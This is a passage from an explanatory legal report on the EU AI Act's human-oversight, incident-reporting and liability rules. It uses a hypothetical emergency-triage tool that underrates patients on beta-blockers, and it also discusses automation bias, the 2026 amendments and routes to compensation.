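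A search for very rare targets will produce mostly false matches even if the software is accurate, and one true match in six is a better result than the looser threshold gave in the police example. The five-in-six figure therefore does not prove that the automated analysis is unsuitable for fighting terrorism, although EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, sees it as proof. EDRi's objection is stronger where it concerns the people wrongly flagged, because officials have treated them as possible terrorists or criminals and looked into their data, even if reviewers clear them.

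The court allowed the screening to continue but set conditions for the review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the requirement that member states lay down clear, precise and objective criteria for staff to use when verifying a match. Article 14(5) of the AI Act specifies how many people must check a face match and how competent they must be, but not what they must check. Comparable criteria for face searches could have required officers to check Choudhury's alibi before they arrested him.

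The court also held that affected people must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. Verfassungsblog (2023) infers that authorities must notify people after confirming a match, which neither the directive nor most national laws expressly required. It also notes that the court treated false matches as a possible reason to find a screening system disproportionate but did not say how many would be too many. A national court would therefore have no limit from the judgment to apply, even to a system in which 99 of every 100 matches were false.

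## What the AI Act requires before harm occurs

In the cases so far, the last person who could have stopped an error was usually a doctor, driver, official or police officer. The AI Act also places duties on people who act much earlier, beginning while the provider is designing a system and continuing for as long as the deployer uses it.

A hypothetical hospital tool shows how the Act's requirements fit together. A company sells a public hospital software for emergency department triage, which means deciding who needs treatment first. A nurse enters each patient's age, symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and temperature. The tool proposes an urgency level from 1 (treat immediately) to 5 (can wait for hours), and the nurse accepts or changes it.

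The tool does not collect information about patients' medicines. Internal bleeding usually makes the heart race, but beta-blockers, a common type of heart medicine, can keep the pulse slow. When a 74-year-old woman on beta-blockers arrives with stomach pain and internal bleeding, she needs a doctor within minutes, but the tool proposes level 4 because her pulse looks normal.

Annex III, point 5(d), of the Act lists triage systems for emergency patients, so the tool is high-risk. It is probably also a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk under Annex I as well. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* confirms that the Act's full requirements apply directly to medical devices but not to cars.

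### Reducing the risk before the sale

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to look for weaknesses in a system before they sell it and for as long as it is in use. They must identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and consider the effects on vulnerable groups, according to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

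The company has to start by reducing risks through the tool's design. It could add a question about medicines or have the tool read them from the patient's record. For risks that it cannot design out, it needs controls, such as a second blood pressure reading before anyone over 65 with stomach pain gets level 4. It must also inform the hospital and, where appropriate, provide training. A warning in the manual is the weakest measure because it works only if the nurse remembers it when the waiting room is full.

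Some risk will remain. The company must judge it acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit. Suppose that 5,000 urgent patients come to the hospital each year and the tool rates 200 of them too low. If nurses catch 90% of these errors, 20 patients a year are left waiting. If they catch only 22%, as the students in the prescribing experiment did when the software failed to flag a danger, 156 patients are left waiting. The company's judgement could therefore depend on a detection rate that it may never have measured. Article 9 requires the company to test the tool against thresholds chosen in advance, but does not explicitly require it to test how well nurses correct the tool's errors.

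Article 9(3) also limits the company's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or through technical information. The company must consider how much training nurses are likely to have and where they will use the tool, but it does not have to solve the hospital's staff shortage.

### Telling the hospital about the tool's limits

Article 13 requires the company to supply instructions that cover the tool's purpose, accuracy, known limitations, required data and oversight measures. If the company knows or could foresee that beta-blockers distort the results, it must include this in the instructions. Where appropriate, it must also include how well the tool performs for particular groups of patients.

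A hospital manager who reads that the tool ignores medicines can add a question about them to the nurses' admission form. If the manager files the instructions away, they don't help the nurses. The company must give the hospital this information, and the hospital has to pass it on to the people who need it.

### What the nurse must be able to do

Article 14(1) requires the company to design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 14(3), as given on the European Commission's page, lets the company build the oversight measures into the tool, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the tool's risks, autonomy and setting.

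Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do. The table applies them to the triage nurse.

| Under Article 14(4), overseers must be able to | What the nurse would need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | To know that the tool ignores medicines, and to notice if it suddenly rates nearly everyone at level 4 |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Reminders or practice cases in which the tool is wrong |
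| Interpret the output correctly | To see which measurements led to level 4, and to know that it is an estimate and does not rule out an emergency |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A button that changes the level at once, without a manager's approval |
| Intervene or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | A way to switch the tool off without losing the list of waiting patients |

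In the case of the woman with internal bleeding, the nurse most needs to know the tool's limits. Knowing that it ignores medicines gives the nurse a reason to ask about them. A nurse who suspects nothing will not press the override button, however easy it is to reach. The company must provide for all five, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". An explanation that takes a minute to read might be appropriate for a loan officer but not for a triage nurse.

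### How accurate the tool must be

Article 15 requires a high-risk AI system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life. The Act sets no minimum, but the provider's instructions must state the level and how it was measured.

High overall accuracy can hide frequent errors in the patients most at risk. If 4% of patients take beta-blockers, and the tool rates 70% of them and 96% of everyone else correctly, its overall accuracy is still 95%. Overall accuracy also counts a missed bleed and a needlessly high rating as equal errors.

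The company must take further precautions if the tool keeps learning after the sale. If it learns from the levels that nurses finally enter, each wrong level 4 that a nurse accepts gives it another example in which level 4 appears to be right. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate this kind of feedback or reduce it as far as possible.

### What the hospital owes

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse lacks the necessary training if they have never heard of the beta-blocker problem, and the necessary authority if they need a doctor's permission to change a level.

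It is less clear whether "support" includes enough time. A nurse who sees 30 patients an hour has two minutes to take each patient's measurements, enter them and check the result. Article 26 sets no staffing level and leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. A hospital could therefore appoint well-trained nurses and still give them too little time to question the tool.

If the hospital controls the tool's input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the tool as the instructions describe. Comparing the tool's levels with later diagnoses can reveal patterns that a single nurse would miss. For example, the hospital could list all patients rated 4 or 5 who went into intensive care within a day. If six out of ten of them took beta-blockers, compared with 4% of all patients, that would strongly suggest that the tool underrates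 the urgency of patients on beta-blockers. The hospital must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.

The hospital must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before it first uses the tool. The assessment describes how and how often the hospital will use the tool, whom the tool could affect, which risks it poses to them, who will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong, including how patients can complain. If staff discuss which patients lack the usual signs of an emergency, they may discover the problem with beta-blockers before it harms anyone.

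This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. If the triage tool were high-risk solely because it is a medical device, the hospital would not have to make the assessment, although the danger to patients would be the same.

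### Who has to deal with automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the Act, on automation bias, may be the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this gives the task to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the right ones. The bias arises in the deployer's workplace. In hospital triage, for example, the company that provides the system controls the screen and the instructions, but the hospital controls the nurse's workload, training and working environment, all of which can contribute to automation bias.

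Article 26(2), the corresponding rule for deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute this difference to EU product safety law, which focuses on whoever supplies the product. They propose reading Article 26(2) together with the rule for providers, so that a hospital's duty to train and support its nurses includes making them aware of automation bias. Courts have not been able to confirm this reading because the duties do not apply yet.

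Being aware of the bias may not prevent it. The company could display a warning at login that users may rely on the tool too much, and claim to have complied. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do this, and argue that it should not be enough because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The prescribing experiment supports their doubts, since the students had been warned that alerts were sometimes wrong and still followed many of them. Other measures can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. For example, adding a second nurse during the evening rush would give each nurse more time per patient, but Article 14(4)(b) does not require this.

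An authority would also struggle to prove automation bias. The nurse may have accepted level 4 because she trusted the tool, or she may have examined the woman carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. The authority can rarely tell which from a single decision. Psychologists usually demonstrate the bias by comparing many decisions in an experiment, which would be slow and expensive for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and records. If a nurse is logged accepting 40 levels in a row, each within three seconds, she probably did not check them.

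In triage, the hospital later finds out who was bleeding, but in hiring people may never agree on the right answer. Without that agreement, nobody can show that the tool led the overseer away from the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that considers its hiring tool fair if the selection rate for every group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to an interview, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails this test. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and one more invitation for a woman would raise the ratio to 100%. A court could use another standard, because EU non-discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics.

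An organisation that complies with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a loan officer who understands automation bias can still follow every score. Laux and Ruschemeier base this argument on the SCHUFA ruling.

### The worry about over-correction

Warnings about automation bias could make overseers reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that a provider might encourage such rejections to protect itself, for instance by displaying doubts about its system's results. If a nurse responded to such doubts by moving many patients up to level 2, the truly urgent ones would wait longer.

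Laux and Ruschemeier reply that the Act's focus on over-reliance may reflect a deliberate choice to tolerate some human mistakes so that people keep making the decisions. Oversight exists to limit the risks of AI, so too many corrections may suit its purpose better than too few. This explains why the Act names automation bias, but it doesn't justify unlimited over-correction, and they accept that a needless override can also violate someone's rights. In the earlier example of a system that was wrong 1% of the time, overseers who overturned 1% of its correct outputs created more errors than they removed.

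Laux and Ruschemeier would have preferred a rule that covered every relevant bias, including algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A hospital that trained its nurses only to distrust an AI tool could make this bias worse.

There is also a case for the Act's flexible wording, because researchers are still working out what causes automation bias in different settings and how it interacts with algorithm aversion. A particular reminder or training course prescribed by law might help triage nurses but not loan officers, and new research could soon show that it was the wrong choice. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the technical standards that accompany the Act to require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with current research. They admit that standards also have weaknesses, including industry's influence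 on their content.

### What organisations actually do

Shortly after the Act's adoption, FRA investigated how organisations were dealing with these risks. Between summer 2024 and early 2025, it held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, covering systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The systems were for asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

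None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They focused on data protection, technical problems and legal or business risks, and some also looked for bias. None of those in education mentioned the right to education, and none in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Organisations that have not considered a right are unlikely to tell the people overseeing their AI systems to protect it.

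The interviewees relied heavily on human oversight to reduce risks, and some supported it with instructions, training or video demonstrations. Among their measures, FRA also lists telling staff clearly that they have the final responsibility, which determines who is blamed for an error but does not help anyone find it. More specific measures included flagging results that might be inaccurate so that a person would check them, and accepting more false positives, and telling users about them, to reduce automation bias. Accepting more false positives could work because people become more willing to report errors when errors are common, but it also gives staff more false alarms to deal with.

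In most cases, it was unclear why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. FRA concludes that human oversight cannot be the only safeguard and is not necessarily the most effective. It also wants independent bodies with enough staff and money to check what organisations report about themselves. Most providers of Annex III systems can certify their own compliance, and deployers can carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment alone.

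FRA's 38 interviews are too few to show how common these practices are. They took place before organisations had official guidance on how to meet their new duties, and none of the five areas was health care. A medical device company is used to formal safety assessments, so the provider of the triage tool might do better on risks to health, though not necessarily on discrimination.

### The law in December 2026

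The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (3 December 2026) confirms that these dates still stand. Since the triage tool probably falls under both annexes, its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the amendments left the core requirements unchanged.

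The delay gives older systems a longer exemption. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the company starts selling the triage tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the new duties might not apply to the tool for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. That deadline would protect the triage tool's patients if a public hospital counts as a public authority. Medical device law applies throughout.

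The Omnibus made other changes that affect oversight:

- Article 4 still requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The hospital's separate duty to appoint competent overseers is stricter.
- A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The triage company could use data on ethnicity, with safeguards, to check whether the tool underrates some groups of patients.
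- Article 25 now specifies what information and help the original provider owes a company that takes over the role of provider, for instance by substantially modifying the system. Without this help, the second company might not know about the first one's design choices.

### The unfinished standard on human oversight

Companies are still waiting for most of the technical detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement of the Act unless an authority shows otherwise.

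The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) reports that the European Commission requested the standards from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, which was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Legal 500 points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again.

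The first harmonised standard appeared in the Official Journal in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management under Article 17, the internal procedures a provider needs to keep its systems compliant. A provider that follows the standard is not presumed to have adequate human oversight. The risk management standard is still unfinished, and a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May.

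The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. DIN says the standard is not specific to any sector and is intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It may therefore improve the design of the triage tool more than it eases the nurse's workload. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the same imbalance in the Act itself.

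WITNESS's *The quiet rooms where the rules of AI are being written* (2026) reports that the remaining standards should be ready by early 2027. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that takes part in the drafting, says that company representatives vastly outnumber those from civil society. It has an interest in a larger role for groups like itself, but others share its concern about who writes the standards and how. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in the process.

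### The draft guidelines on classification

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026), the triage tool stays high-risk even if a nurse confirms every level it assigns. Legal 500 adds that a disclaimer in the terms of use would not change this classification if the company's marketing promoted a high-risk use.

The draft guidelines also affect the exemption for Annex III systems that perform only a preparatory task. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory under the draft. A program that sorts patient files by date might qualify for the exemption, but one that recommends how long a patient can wait would not.

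Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must register the decision, but nobody has to approve it in advance. Some of FRA's interviewees gave different answers about the same system. FRA describes software that assesses an asylum seeker's language to help establish where the person comes from. A provider might call this preparatory, but if the result is wrong and the official does not correct it, the person could lose the chance of asylum. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that providers should have to consider automation bias before they claim the exemption, since even a system meant only to support an official can influence the decision.

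The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the final version. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, says the Commission aimed to adopt it by the end of the year. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. Those could clarify whether the "support" a hospital owes its nurses includes enough time to check the tool.

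## What the law offers after harm has occurred

Suppose the nurse accepts the triage tool's level 4, and the woman with internal bleeding dies in the waiting room. Under EU law, authorities should then learn of the death, so that they can stop the tool from making the same mistake elsewhere, and the woman's family should be able to claim compensation. Separate laws govern reporting and compensation.

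### What providers have to report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, in the country where the incident happened. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
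- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report the incident as soon as it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table shows the longest the provider may take to report after learning of the incident.

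| Type of incident | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including serious injuries and rights infringements | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

A widespread infringement breaks EU law in a way that harms the shared interests of people in several member states. A provider that needs more time to investigate can first send an incomplete report.

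Industry had criticised many terms in the definition as vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). On 26 September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance to clarify them and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It does not appear to have published a final version by early December, though the law firm Latham & Watkins expected one to apply from 2 August 2026.

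The time limits start only when somebody learns of the incident. If an AI system and a radiologist both miss a cancer, the error may come to light only if someone looks at the old scan again, perhaps two years later. Article 72 therefore requires providers to monitor their systems after the sale. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* reports that Spain's AI supervisory agency suggests automatic alerts when a system's indicators change and regular tests of its accuracy. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish an EU template for monitoring plans.

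### When a wrong output counts as the cause

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect. In one of the Commission's examples, a wrong analysis of a medical image leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, which harms the patient. In another, a system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, and the doctor overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. In a third, a bank refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score.

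In each example, a person or organisation acts on the output, and the output still counts as a cause. If a human decision broke the chain of causation, providers would rarely have to report errors in systems that people oversee.

The answer can depend on what would have happened instead of the wrong output. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, students missed the dangerous medicine in 77.8% of cases when the software failed to give an alert. The table compares this with the experiment's other two conditions.

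| Compared with | Dangers missed | Share of the misses that would have been avoided |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 49.1% | 37% |
| Software that gives the correct alert | 8.3% | 89% |

The second comparison fits the Commission's test better, because the test removes only the incident, which here is the missing alert. On that comparison, the software's failure probably caused the harm. A provider might prefer the first comparison, because most of the students who missed the danger would have missed it without the software too. Both percentages assume that a missing alert never helped a student find the danger.

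The test works less well when several systems fail together. If a bank refuses anyone who gets a poor score from either of two systems, and both wrongly give a woman a poor score, correcting only one score would not have got her the loan. Neither error therefore passes the test on its own. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that a single system causes each incident. It gives the example of pricing software in the German fuel market, where competing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the companies.

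### Whether a failure to notice is a user error

The draft excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The company behind the triage tool could argue that the nurse made such an error by accepting level 4, and that it therefore has nothing to report.

This argument is weak if the nurse simply trusted the tool. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems with automation bias in mind, so they can hardly call that bias unexpected. The Commission's example of the misled physician would also make little sense if trusting a wrong output counted as an unexpected error.

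The exclusion is harder to apply to careless overseers. A nurse who accepts 40 triage levels in a row, each within three seconds, is not doing her job, but a provider could foresee this in an overcrowded emergency department. Similarly, Uber prohibited its test drivers from using their phones, but it had caught 18 of them breaking the rule before the fatal crash in Tempe. The exclusion fits better if a hospital uses the triage tool for a purpose the provider could not have foreseen.

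The provider carries out the first investigation and has an interest in blaming the user. The final guidance could prevent disputes by stating that an overseer's failure to notice a wrong output is not, by itself, an unexpected error.

### Whether one refused loan is serious enough

The refused loan in the European Commission's example causes no injury or property damage, so the provider of the bank's AI system would have to report it only as an infringement of fundamental rights. Article 3(49) does not require such an infringement to be serious, although it uses that word for the other harms. But the Commission wants providers to report only infringements that significantly interfere with Charter rights "on a large scale". It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

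If the woman's score of 590 was just below the bank's minimum because somebody had recorded a career break by mistake, the refusal harmed one person and the provider would not have to report it under the draft. If the software marks down everyone who has taken a career break, and the bank therefore refuses reliable women far more often than reliable men, the provider might have to report the pattern. The draft gives the similar example of a credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. However, it doesn't specify how many people must be affected for the harm to count as large-scale, or whether a higher refusal rate is enough when the system excludes nobody completely.

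The provider can report the pattern only if someone compares refusal rates. The limit also applies no matter how badly an error affects one person. If police in an EU country held an innocent man for ten hours because of a false face match, as happened to Alvi Choudhury in Britain, the provider might have nothing to report. The draft's example of a reportable case is a system that "frequently" misidentifies people from different backgrounds.

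The Commission has a practical reason for its limit, but the Act sets no such limit for rights infringements, so a court could decide that a single grave violation is enough.

### Injuries from medical devices and cars

Article 73(10) of the AI Act requires providers of medical devices to report only infringements of fundamental rights. They must report injuries and deaths under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. If the triage tool is a medical device, its manufacturer must report the woman's death to the authority responsible for medical devices. The time limits are 15, 10 and 2 days, similar to those in the AI Act. The regulation also covers incidents that could have led to death or serious harm, so the manufacturer might have had to report the error even if a doctor had found the bleed in time.

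The regulation is also clearer about some user errors. According to the European Commission, the regulation's definition of an incident includes errors caused by a device's ergonomic features and inadequate information from the manufacturer. If the screen hid the patient's pulse from the nurse, or the manual did not mention that the tool ignores medicines, the manufacturer could not dismiss the death as the nurse's mistake.

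If the tool also underrated patients from one ethnic group, the manufacturer might have to report the injuries under the Medical Device Regulation and the discrimination under the AI Act. The reports could go to two authorities, and each might see only part of the problem unless they compared reports.

Article 73 does not apply to cars, which have their own safety rules. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same category. The Commission must add reporting requirements like those in Article 73 to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

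### What happens after an incident

The deployer is often the first to learn of a harm. Under Article 26(5), a deployer such as a hospital, bank or police force that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not respond within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The deployer must also stop using the system if it has reason to believe that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights.

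The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, which can mean repairing, disabling, withdrawing or recalling the system. Because an immediate repair could destroy evidence, Article 73(6) requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission says such alterations can include software updates and changes to log files. A company that wanted to add a question about medicines to its tool the day after a death would have to notify the authorities first, and would be wise to keep a copy of the old version.

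The authority has seven days after the report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall or a ban. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities. Article 77, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lets these bodies obtain the documentation they need through the market surveillance authority. An equality body could use this power to find out whether a bank had tested its software for bias.

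Some reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI. It is responsible for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a recruitment tool that a company has built on its own language model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover to make it comply. Companies that break their duties under the Act can also be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (whichever is higher for a large company), but the people harmed receive none of the money from these fines or penalties.

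### When the reporting duty starts

Article 73 of the Act originally required providers to report serious incidents from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which classify high-risk systems and set out most of the duties for them. Article 73 is in another chapter, so it seems at first to have applied since that date.

Providers probably do not have to report incidents yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 111(2) also exempts older systems from nearly the whole Act, including the reporting duty in Article 73. If a bank starts using a credit scoring system in early 2027 and the system's design never changes, the provider may never have to report an incident under the Act.

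The amending law gives no separate date for Article 73, so the Commission or a court could still take a different view of when it applies. The Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to report injuries, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

### Complaints and explanations

Article 85 allows anyone who has reason to believe that someone has broken the AI Act to complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so a nurse, a patients' association or a journalist can complain. The AI Office can also investigate after a complaint. But the market surveillance authority only has to take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures. The Act does not guarantee the complainant compensation or a decision on the individual case.

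Article 86 gives a person the right to have the deployer explain what role the AI system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right applies if the deployer used the output of an Annex III system to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision may not apply if a person had real influence over the decision, because it may then fall outside Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such condition, so a job applicant could ask for an explanation even if a recruiter had read her file and seriously considered the software's recommendation. She might then learn that she ranked low because a degree was missing from her record, an error the recruiter had not noticed.

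The right to an explanation does not cover a patient harmed by a scan-reading program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device under Annex I. Other laws can restrict the right, which may matter most in policing. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will add little for borrowers who can rely on the new Consumer Credit Directive. Like an explanation under the GDPR, the explanation it provides covers a single decision and does not reveal patterns of discrimination.

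### Claims against the manufacturer

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they must rely on other laws. The most important new one is the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put into national law. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and treats software as a product and an AI provider as its manufacturer. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

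The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used it only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim did not use for work at all.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a single wrong output does not necessarily make it defective. A program that finds 90% of cancers may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a patient whose cancer it missed might have no claim. The family of the woman on beta-blockers has a stronger case, because the tool was likely to underrate all patients on beta-blockers and the company could have prevented this by having it ask about medicines. A warning in the manual would not make an otherwise defective tool safe.

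The family may be unable to show how the software went wrong, so the directive makes the proof easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the family's claim is plausible. It must presume that the tool was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The family shows that the tool broke mandatory safety rules intended to prevent this kind of damage.
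- The family shows that an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.

If the tool was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the family only needs to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The manufacturer can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

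A breach of Article 14 could therefore help the family even though the AI Act offers no compensation. If the company had made it impossible for nurses to override the tool's levels, the court could presume a defect. But until Article 14 applies to the tool, the family would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices.

The tool's logs may also be gone by the time the family sues. The family generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires the hospital to keep the logs for only six months.

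### When the overseer is also at fault

Under the Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer owes the family full compensation even if the nurse should have caught the error, because a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer may then try to recover part of the compensation from the hospital under national law.

The Miami jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility for the crash and the driver the rest. If the same crash happened in the EU and a court found the car defective, the people standing beside the road could instead claim all of their compensation from the manufacturer. A court could reduce or refuse the driver's own compensation if the driver was partly at fault.

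The directive applies to manufacturers, so a family suing the hospital for giving the nurse too little time usually has to prove negligence under national law. The directive probably doesn't cover software that a police force or tax authority develops for its own use either, because it applies to products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. A Spanish woman attacked after a low VioGén rating would therefore have to rely mainly on the rules for claims against the state.

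### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim that negligence in providing or using an AI system harmed them. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the system's wrong output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year.

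The proposal could have helped people who suffered no physical harm, because it covered any damage that national negligence law recognised. A job applicant might have used it to obtain documents about the software that rejected her application. Without it, the rules on evidence and proof in negligence claims still differ from country to country.

But the proposal would have done little for many victims of failed human oversight. Its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person, who then assessed the situation and acted. The Commission reasoned that a victim could trace such harm to a human decision as easily as if no AI had been involved. The scan experiments cast doubt on this, because it is hard to tell whether a radiologist would have found a cancer without the AI's false all-clear.

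### Compensation for discrimination alone

Someone who loses a loan or a job through discrimination but suffers no injury cannot rely on the Product Liability Directive. Under its preamble, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not by themselves give rise to a claim. A rejected applicant who was then diagnosed with depression might try to claim for that, but she would still have to show that the recruitment tool was unsafe in the directive's sense.

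EU equality law offers a better route. It prohibits sex discrimination at work and in access to services such as credit, and requires member states to provide real and effective compensation. The woman refused a loan because of a career break only has to present facts that suggest discrimination. The bank must then prove that it did not discriminate, for instance by showing that its treatment of career breaks was justified and necessary.

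When a woman suspects that a bank refused her a loan because of her sex, the bank holds most of the facts she needs. If she could show that it refused 30% of women and 20% of men with similar finances, a court might well require the bank to justify the difference. But in *Meister* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. A court may take into account an employer's refusal to disclose any information, but this helps only an applicant who is willing to sue without knowing what the records contain. An equality body might be able to obtain some of the evidence for the loan applicant under Article 77 of the AI Act.

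To claim for the loss of the loan itself, she must also show that she would have received it without the discrimination. An explanation that her score would have been 612 without the career break could prove this, but the refusal rates cannot, because many of the women would have been refused anyway. In hiring, an applicant can receive compensation even if she would not have got the job, but member states may limit the amount, and Germany limits it to three months' pay.

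Protection also depends on the reason for the discrimination. Outside work, EU law prohibits discrimination in access to services on grounds of sex and racial or ethnic origin, but has no equally broad rule for age, religion, disability or sexual orientation. The EU's racial equality law does not cover different treatment based on nationality, although national law or another EU rule may prohibit it. A parent in the Netherlands selected for a fraud check because she was a foreign national might therefore have to argue that the selection rule disadvantaged people of her ethnic origin.

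She could also claim compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR, because the Dutch authority had used data on nationality unlawfully. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that people can claim for distress and other non-material harm, and that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. They must still prove that the infringement harmed them.

Individual claims may not be worth the cost when each person has lost little. EU law allows approved organisations to sue on behalf of consumers, and a provision of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of laws they can enforce. That provision has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the European Union. Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a consumer association could sue a lender whose software breaks them. Rejected job applicants would need another route, because they are not acting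 as consumers.

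## Why the checks failed and what reduces missed errors

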